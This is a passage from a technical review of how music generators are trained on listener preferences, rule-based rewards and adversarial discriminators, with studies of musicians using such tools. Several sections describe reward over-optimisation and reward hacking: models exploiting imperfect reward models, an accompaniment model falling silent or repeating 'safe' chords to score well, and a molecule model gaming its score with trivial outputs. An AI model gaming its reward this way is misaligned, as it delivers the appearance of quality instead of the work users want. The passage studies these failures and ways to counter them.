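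Two of the researchers judged 30 of the Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One agreed with the votes on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. Thirty pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but if the pattern is real, it suggests that people who study generated music share standards that ordinary users don't. The 60% agreement in MusicRL would then reflect the difference between Google's researchers and its users as much as the subjectivity of music.

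On a test that included recordings of real music, listeners rated the real music highest, but TuneJury ranked it below the output of two versions of MusicGen, an older generator. Nearly all of TuneJury's training pairs compared one machine-made clip with another. Even in the pairs with real recordings, crowdworkers preferred them only 59% of the time. A generator trained against TuneJury would get little reward for sounding more like real music.

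### Over-optimisation in music

MusicRL began to over-optimise the user-preference reward in under 2,000 training steps, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise. If training on user preferences continued for too long, the text-match score fell sharply, so a user who asked for a slow waltz might get different music that the reward model scored highly. To avoid this, Cideron and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by checking several scores and listening to the output.

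A reward model that is right 60% of the time makes many errors that MusicLM can learn to exploit during training. The users had also compared clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one being trained, so from the start the reward model was scoring music unlike the clips it had learned from. The researchers suggest collecting new choices on the current model's clips as training proceeds. Ye and Benton later did something similar with critiques.

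But the number of steps may exaggerate the difference between the rewards. All the runs used the same settings, including the weight on the KL penalty. The average preference score rose by at least 3 points, from −1.5 to over 1.5, while the text-match score rose by only 0.13. The researchers had rescaled the quality score to run from 0 to 1. Unless they also rescaled the preference score, it would have pushed the model much harder at each step.

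The reward model probably overestimated the improvement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a clip that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time, but raters preferred the model trained on user choices in 74% of decided comparisons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters were different people from the users and heard a version from before the end of training.

The quality reward had a similar problem. When the music generator was trained on it alone, scores from the user-preference model began to fall after 10,000 steps. Quality and appeal had improved together until then, but further gains in predicted quality removed something users liked.

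To test over-optimisation, Kim and colleagues had a small generator make nine clips for each of 100 prompts, then fine-tuned it on the 90 clips that TuneJury scored highest. They tried three learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The distance in the table measures how much the clips, as a collection, differ from a set of real recordings.

| Learning rate | TuneJury score | Distance from real music |
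|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.26 | 1.76 |
| Low | −0.10 | 2.05 |
| Medium | 0.11 | 2.04 |
| High | 0.15 | 2.43 |

Going from the medium to the high rate adds very little reward and a lot of drift. Kim and colleagues regard this trade-off as evidence that TuneJury reflects real preferences. The evidence seems weak, because a score that favoured loud guitars would also lead a generator away from real music as a whole. The distance measure is limited too, since music can differ from a reference collection and still be good.

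When they repeated the cycle at the low rate, the TuneJury score fell each round, and by the third round it was lower than before training. In ordinary over-optimisation the proxy score keeps rising, so this decline looks more like damage from repeatedly training on a handful of the model's own clips.

Another experiment kept the weights fixed and adjusted the random noise from which each clip starts. This moved TangoFlux, a generator with a low initial score, closer to real music and improved how well it matched its prompts. A generator with a higher initial score moved further from real music and matched its prompts slightly less well. An imperfect judge can apparently help a weak generator, perhaps because it detects obvious faults more reliably than it ranks good music.

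### Songs with words

MusicRL's successors generate whole songs from lyrics, so a program can also check whether the singing matches the words. *LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a song generator from Tencent that learned from people's choices about musicality and from automatic checks on everything else.

They had a language model write 20,000 sets of lyrics, and LeVo sang each of them several times, guided by a written description, a sample of music or both. They then built three collections of better and worse songs:

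- For lyrics, a speech recogniser counted the sounds that the singer got wrong. Two songs formed a pair if their error counts differed by more than 40.
- For the match to the prompt, a model similar to MuLan scored each song. The better song had to pass a minimum score and beat the other by a clear margin.
- For musicality, crowdworkers ranked songs for 4,000 of the lyrics. The researchers kept the comparisons on which people largely agreed, trained a reward model on them and used it to score all the songs. They raised the required difference in score until the reward model's pairs were more than 80% accurate, which left about 60,000 pairs.

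The last step is a practical way to deal with the low agreement that Cideron and colleagues found. A reward model that is often wrong about close pairs can still be right about pairs that are far apart, and a generator can produce as many songs as needed to find such pairs. TuneJury shows the same pattern, with about 46% accuracy on its closest pairs and 97% on those furthest apart. The drawback is that LeVo learns only the tastes that most of the crowd shares. Guo and colleagues criticized the filters used for pictures for the same reason.

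Lei and colleagues used DPO to train three copies of the generator, one on each collection, and then blended them by taking a weighted average of their weights:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_{\text{lyrics}} + w_2\theta_{\text{prompt}} + w_3\theta_{\text{musicality}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

Changing the $w$ values shifts the balance, for example towards clearer words, without further training. The table compares the copies using automatic measures, including predicted enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 10.

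| Training pairs | Errors in the lyrics | Match to description | Predicted enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 |
| Lyrics | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 |
| Prompt | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 |
| Musicality | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 |
| All pairs in one training run | 7.5% | 0.33 | 7.76 |
| Blend of the three copies | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 |

Each copy improved most on the quality its training pairs were chosen for. Training on musicality made the words slightly less accurate, and the blend kept most of each copy's gain. But the differences in predicted enjoyment are tiny, and the same model was used both to choose the training pairs for matching the description and to measure the match afterward. (The paper's text gives the lyrics copy's error rate as 7.0% instead of 6.5%.)

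A listening test with ten music professionals who had no part in the training provides better evidence. They rated songs from 1 to 5. Preference training raised the overall rating from 3.18 to 3.42, the appeal of the melody from 3.71 to 3.93 and the accuracy of the lyrics from 3.18 to 3.38. Sound quality hardly changed. Suno V4.5, a commercial system, still scored higher overall, at 3.59. The test compared LeVo with all its preference training to LeVo with none, so the ratings don't show how much the crowd's choices contributed. The automatic pairs could account for the more accurate lyrics, which may have made the songs seem better in general.

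The conflict between words and music appears in other systems. *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) reports that training for accurate lyrics often made songs less musical, while training for a closer match in style tended to make them more musical. Its developers therefore used training pairs in which the preferred song had to be good in both musicality and lyrics. By their automatic measures, this worked better than merging models trained separately for each preference. The error rate in the lyrics fell to 13%, compared with 18% for the merged models and 27% with no preference training.

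### Preferences without listeners

Some of the "preferences" used to train music generators come from programs rather than listeners. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) chose its pairs of songs with SongEval, a program that predicts how people would rate a song, and kept those with a large enough gap in score. *JAM* (2025) also uses SongEval, over three rounds in which the model generates new songs, receives scores and trains on the resulting pairs. One of its set-ups adds a penalty for failing to reproduce real songs, to limit over-optimisation. SongEval learned from human ratings, so these generators learn people's tastes indirectly, but nobody listened to the songs in the pairs. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), a general audio-language model scores the music against written criteria. Developers can then reward a new quality by editing the criteria, without collecting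 more judgements.

Some developers still pay people to listen to songs and judge them. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting separate human judgements of musicality, lyrics and match to the prompt, and training a reward model on each. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how StepFun, an AI company, used a much smaller amount of expert feedback for its song generator. Music experts ranked four songs for each of about 2,000 combinations of lyrics and description, and the researchers trained the generator with DPO on the pair with the largest gap in each group.

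All five reported automatic measures improved. Predicted musicality rose from 5.64 to 5.75 out of 10, and the similarity between music and description rose from 0.416 to 0.447. In MusicRL, by contrast, training on user choices slightly lowered the match to the text. StepFun's experts were told to consider whether a song followed its description, while Google's users had no instructions, which may explain the difference. If so, what the model learned depended on the instructions as well as on the listeners' tastes.

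It is hard to tell from the improvement how much more listeners would enjoy the music. The finished model ranked fourth among the systems shown on a public leaderboard based on blind votes, but voters didn't compare it with the version from before preference training. The report also gives no measure of how much scores would vary if the model generated the songs again.

StepFun's account is unusually detailed for a company. Lei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the leading commercial tools they considered, including Suno and Udio, had fully disclosed its technical details. These services compare well with research systems in listening tests, but those results don't show how much of their quality comes from listeners' feedback.

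All these methods combine many people's judgements into one standard. If listeners split 72% to 28% on a typical pair, as in the calculation for MusicRL, a perfect model of the majority would still choose the clip that 28% of them like less. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) describes a method meant to learn one person's taste instead. The listener ranks a few pieces without giving reasons. A language model then writes a description of what that listener seems to value, generates new music to fit it and revises the description after the next ranking.

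## Music corrected by rules, live partners and musicians

Years before MusicRL learned from listeners' choices, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) corrected generated melodies with rules inspired by a composition textbook. The method started with a small network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. In that network's melodies, 63% of the notes belonged to runs that repeated the same note too many times.

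### Rules for a melody

The researchers rewarded melodies for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the key's home note), resolving large leaps, and playing and repeating motifs, which are short musical figures. They penalised excessive repetition. To keep the melodies close to real music, they also rewarded each note for being likely under the original network:

$$\text{reward for note } a = \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r_{\text{rules}}(a, s)}{c}.$$

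Here $s$ is the melody so far, and a smaller $c$ gives the rules more influence. Two of the three versions they tested also rewarded unpredictability in the new model's choices, which turns the first term into a KL penalty with $c$ in the role of $\beta$. The penalty for excessive repetition was 100 points and $c$ was 0.5, so ideal training would multiply a melody's probability by $e^{-200}$ for a single instance, effectively banning it.

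The table compares 100,000 melodies from the original network with 100,000 from one of the KL versions.

| Measure | Original | Trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessively repeated run | 63.3% | 0.02% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 90.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% |
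| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.09% |

The rule about a single highest note failed, probably because its reward was only 3 points and came at the end of the melody. Training halved a reward's value for every note of delay, so those 3 points were worth about 0.003 ten notes earlier.

The original network hardly ever left the key, although its melodies were usually dull. A tune that repeats one note stays in key and has no leaps to resolve. The penalty for repetition rules out that tune, but a finger exercise that runs up and down the scale would still satisfy most of the rules. The rules check for properties that good melodies tend to have, but many bad melodies have them too. The last two rows of the table show another gap, which is that the trained model played many motifs but almost never returned to one. Listeners need to hear a motif again to recognise it as a theme.

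Jaques and colleagues called their rules incomplete and relied on the original network to supply what the rules left out. When they trained a model on the rules alone, the original network gave that model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as if all 38 possible notes were equally likely. They chose $c$ partly by ear, because they found the melodies at 0.5 the most pleasing.

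In 192 comparisons by online raters, all three trained versions did significantly better than the original network. The original was easy to beat, but the rules had removed a fault that listeners could hear. When the researchers applied the method to designing molecules, the model scored well with trivial outputs, such as a long chain of carbon atoms, so they had to add more penalties.

### Accompanying a player

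A live accompanist has to choose each chord before hearing the note it will accompany. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, built a model that does this for a player's melody. If $x_t$ is the melody and $y_t$ the chord at time $t$, measured in sixteenth notes, the probability of an accompaniment is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x_{<t}, y_{<t}).$$

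The chord depends only on what both partners have already played. A model trained only to imitate finished songs chooses these chords badly, because those songs contain few mistakes and no recoveries. After a wrong chord, it tends to continue its own progression regardless of the melody. Chen and colleagues suspected the same problem, called exposure bias, in image editors.

The researchers therefore let the model accompany whole melodies from a collection of 38,000 song excerpts and rewarded it for chords that fitted, without anyone labelling examples. One kind of reward model worked like MuLan, but matched melodies with chords. Another learned to tell real pairs of melody and chords from random ones. The first mainly improved the harmony, and the second mainly the timing.

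ReaLchords also changes the purpose of the KL penalty by using a teacher that receives the whole melody, $\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, as the reference instead of the starting model. If the next note will clash with C major, the teacher gives that chord a low probability, so the penalty is larger when the student makes it likely. The student doesn't receive the next note in advance, but it can learn how melodies usually continue from the notes so far.

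The researchers measured harmony by how often the melody note belonged to the current chord. Imitation alone scored 37%, learning from the teacher raised this to 46%, and adding the rewards raised it to 48%. A version with extra reward models for short passages reached 54%, compared with 71% in the real songs. When the researchers suddenly moved a melody into a distant key, the models with training beyond imitation recovered, but the imitation-only model didn't.

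The gain in harmony came with a loss of rhythmic variety. The imitator's chord lengths were about as varied as if it had used nine durations equally often, compared with about four for ReaLchords. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had shifted toward "safer" progressions. Without penalties for silence, repetition and stopping early, it took the even safer option of silence, resting for 28% of the time that the melody was playing, compared with 3% in real songs. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to ask questions when edits were risky and asking carried no penalty.

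Ten musicians compared pairs of accompaniments and preferred both versions of ReaLchords to the imitator and to a model that had learned only from the teacher. However, the clips lasted eight seconds, which is too short for a repetitive accompaniment to become tiresome.

### A discriminator against safe chords

A few chords can fit almost any melody. The C major chord (C, E, G) and G7 (G, B, D, F) together cover six of the seven notes in the C major scale. A model that alternates between them at the right moments can score well for harmony throughout a song.

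Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, add a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. If it estimates a probability $D(y)$ that a sequence is real, the model earns an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D(y)).$$

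A sequence that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be real gets a reward of 0.11, and one it rates 90% likely gets 2.30. The model also receives the reward for fitting the melody and penalties for faults such as silence. Repeating a few safe chords should lower the discriminator's estimate, and copying a realistic progression that ignores the melody lowers the reward for fit.

The discriminator keeps training as the model improves, but it mustn't improve too quickly. If it confidently rejected everything, the model would have no useful differences in reward to learn from. After a short warm-up, the researchers update it only when the model's average extra reward exceeds 1, which corresponds to an estimate of about 63%. They updated the discriminator only 67 times during 1,000 updates to the model.

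The table shows harmony, measured as before, and variety, measured by the Vendi score (roughly the number of distinct patterns in a collection). GAPT is the new method.

| Model | Harmony, test melodies | Variety, test melodies | Harmony, live | Variety, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 44.8% | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 48.4% | 21.0 | 46.2% | 9.8 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | – | – |
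| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 46.7% | 11.8 |
| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | – | – |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, because the ReaLchords model in this test had trained on fewer songs. The discriminator restored most of the lost variety, and this gain in variety was several times larger than the differences between three training runs. The harmony gain was only slightly larger than those differences. With a version of GRPO instead of PPO, the discriminator raised variety similarly, from 16.9 to 26.6.

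More variety isn't always better, as the imitator's poor harmony shows. On a separate collection of unfamiliar songs, it scored 16.4 for variety, compared with 11.0 for the real accompaniments and 11.3 for GAPT. GARDO and DiverseGRPO restore variety in images by rewarding differences between outputs. A discriminator instead compares the output with real examples, so it can also discourage chords that are varied but unmusical. One weakness of the variety scores is that Wu and colleagues calculated them with part of a reward model used in training.

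The discriminator could not replace the rules. When the researchers removed all the penalties, the model learned to write sequences that broke the chord format and couldn't be scored for harmony. Doubling the discriminator's weight also reduced harmony on the test melodies to 45.6%, as the model followed the player less closely.

### What players noticed

Twelve experienced musicians then played a keyboard with three models, the imitator, ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. They used a system adapted from *ReaLJam* (2025), an interface for playing with ReaLchords. With each model, they played a fixed melody, improvised with a key change halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords.

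GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions, but its lead over ReaLchords was significant only for how quickly it adapted and how much control the player felt. On the third question, whether the harmony matched the melody, the difference was not significant, and the measured harmony in these sessions was almost the same for both models. One musician said that ReaLchords kept "giving me the same two chords" and was "a little boring", although the harmony was fine.

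Variety may explain why GAPT seemed quicker. If the same chord fits both the old phrase and the new one, a player who changes direction hears no response, even though the harmony score stays high. The two models were also trained on different songs, so the ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

Tests with a simulated partner were misleading. When the researchers paired the models with a second network that improvised melodies and adapted to the chords, the imitator did best, scoring 65.0% for harmony and 18.1 for variety. With people, it had the worst harmony of the three models. The simulated partner had learned to accommodate other players, so the imitator seldom had to recover from a mistake.

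### Songwriters who generate and select

Musicians who aren't playing live can listen to a passage again, discard it or move it elsewhere. *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 13 teams, 61 people in all, who had written songs of up to three minutes with any AI tools they liked. Some teams first tried models that produced a whole song at once, but couldn't control them. Most teams generated lyrics, melodies, basslines and drums separately, then assembled the song themselves.

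One team generated more than 450 melodies and basslines, used a program to select the catchiest melodies, and gave them to an artist. Another generated 10,000 lines of death metal lyrics. Selection is a weak form of feedback because it leaves each fragment unchanged, so the teams also edited. One musician combined generated melodies, chords and drums into a ballad, and a colleague wrote a bassline that seemed to follow from the material. A rapper decided to change only the pitch of the generated phrases and never delete a note, so that the model's contribution would remain audible.

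The teams sometimes corrected a model by giving it music. One participant who wanted a rising line gave the model a rising line to continue. Another team made a darker chorus by regenerating the melody to suit the accompaniment, then the accompaniment to suit the new melody, and repeating this several times.

None of the models for separate parts accounted for the whole song, so the musicians had to decide how the chorus should differ from the verse and whether a section should return unchanged. One team planned to repeat a section, realised this was boring, and had a model reharmonise the ending. These accounts describe how people worked, but the survey didn't compare the songs with versions made in fewer rounds.

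### Asking for changes in words

Newer systems turn a written description into finished audio, which makes the first attempt easier but small corrections harder. In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2025) gave 17 producers an hour to make a track with MusicGen and a program that separates a recording into instruments. The producers could generate as many clips as they wanted.

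The producers often wanted precise corrections, such as setting the tempo and key so that a clip would fit the rest of a track, or getting one instrument by itself. A producer who requested a marimba solo often got other instruments mixed in. The interface had no way to edit a result. One producer wanted to add a second prompt that would change "only a part of it", but a new prompt produced a new clip. Satisfaction with the tool's responsiveness and control was mixed. Sixteen of the 17 said they would use it when looking for ideas, but only three chose listening to its output directly as a suitable use.

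Ronchini and colleagues didn't report the number of rounds, but two other studies give some idea of how many people need. In *VidTune* (2026), people making music for videos were rarely satisfied with the first result and generated an average of 15 tracks each. They corrected the music by adding restrictions such as "no strings", often because the model had filled in details they hadn't mentioned. In *MIDI-LLM* (2025), 58 hobby songwriters listened to 4,002 suggestions over a week and accepted 594, about one in seven. Some of those suggestions came from models that ignored the songwriters' written settings, so the acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of how well written instructions work.

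According to *MusGU+* (2026), musicians find it particularly hard to specify in a prompt how a piece should develop over time, its arrangement and its expressive detail. *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (2025) adds that jazz and hip-hop musicians use different vocabularies, and that both may differ from the captions used with music models.

*From Prompting to Describing* (2026) compared people's prompts with listeners' descriptions of the resulting music. Genre words usually reappeared in the descriptions in some form, since a request for rock produces guitars and drums that listeners can name. Words about a story, which appeared in 74% of prompts, were the least likely to reappear. A model can make a song about a lighthouse keeper slow and quiet, but listeners can't learn from the instruments that she burned a letter.

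In *Live Music Models* (2025), musicians used prompts to steer a continuous stream of music. They could change its general direction but had trouble making fine adjustments. One found that an added prompt could "take over the track".

Several newer tools try to change one part of a piece and preserve the rest. *MusicWeaver* (2025) lets users revise a piece through an explicit plan of the music. Twenty people with musical or technical experience tried it and rated its edits as more controllable and less disruptive than those of a rival system. *IteraSong* (2026) shows the user the tracks, sections and notes, and keeps a record of each revision. It was tested in 20 sessions of ten edits each, but a language model carried out the requests and nobody judged the sound.

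### The same fault, four correctors

Rules work best for faults that are wrong in any song, such as a chord sequence in an invalid format. Repetition is harder to handle because it is only sometimes a fault. The repetition penalty in GAPT applies only when the same chord repeats more than four times in a row, so an accompaniment that alternates between C major and G7 for an entire song avoids it. Developers could ban this alternation too, but the ban would also rule out good songs that need only two chords.

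A discriminator can penalise the alternation without anyone having described it, provided that such long alternations are rare in real songs. But it has no information about what this player wants. GAPT's discriminator learned from pop and folk songs, so it may also penalise a two-chord drone that a musician would enjoy playing over.

A fellow player can force a change by moving to a key that neither chord fits. This corrects a mismatch immediately and without words, but it doesn't help if the chords fit but are boring. The correction is also temporary, because GAPT's weights stay fixed during a session and an earlier change of key eventually drops out of its input. That input covers at most 64 beats, or 48 seconds at the tempo used with the musicians.

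A musician reviewing a recording can decide that the two chords suit the verse but that the chorus needs something else. The other three can't easily make that judgement, because it depends on the plan for the song. The musician still needs a tool that can change only the chorus, and may have to make the same correction in the next song.

Musicians reviewing generated music can also change their own plans. Several producers studied by Ronchini and colleagues didn't get what they had asked for and built something different around the result. One said that the tool had "redefined my project", and another moved clips meant as main elements into the background. Keeping a clip therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the music got closer to the producer's original idea, since the producer may have changed the idea to fit the music.
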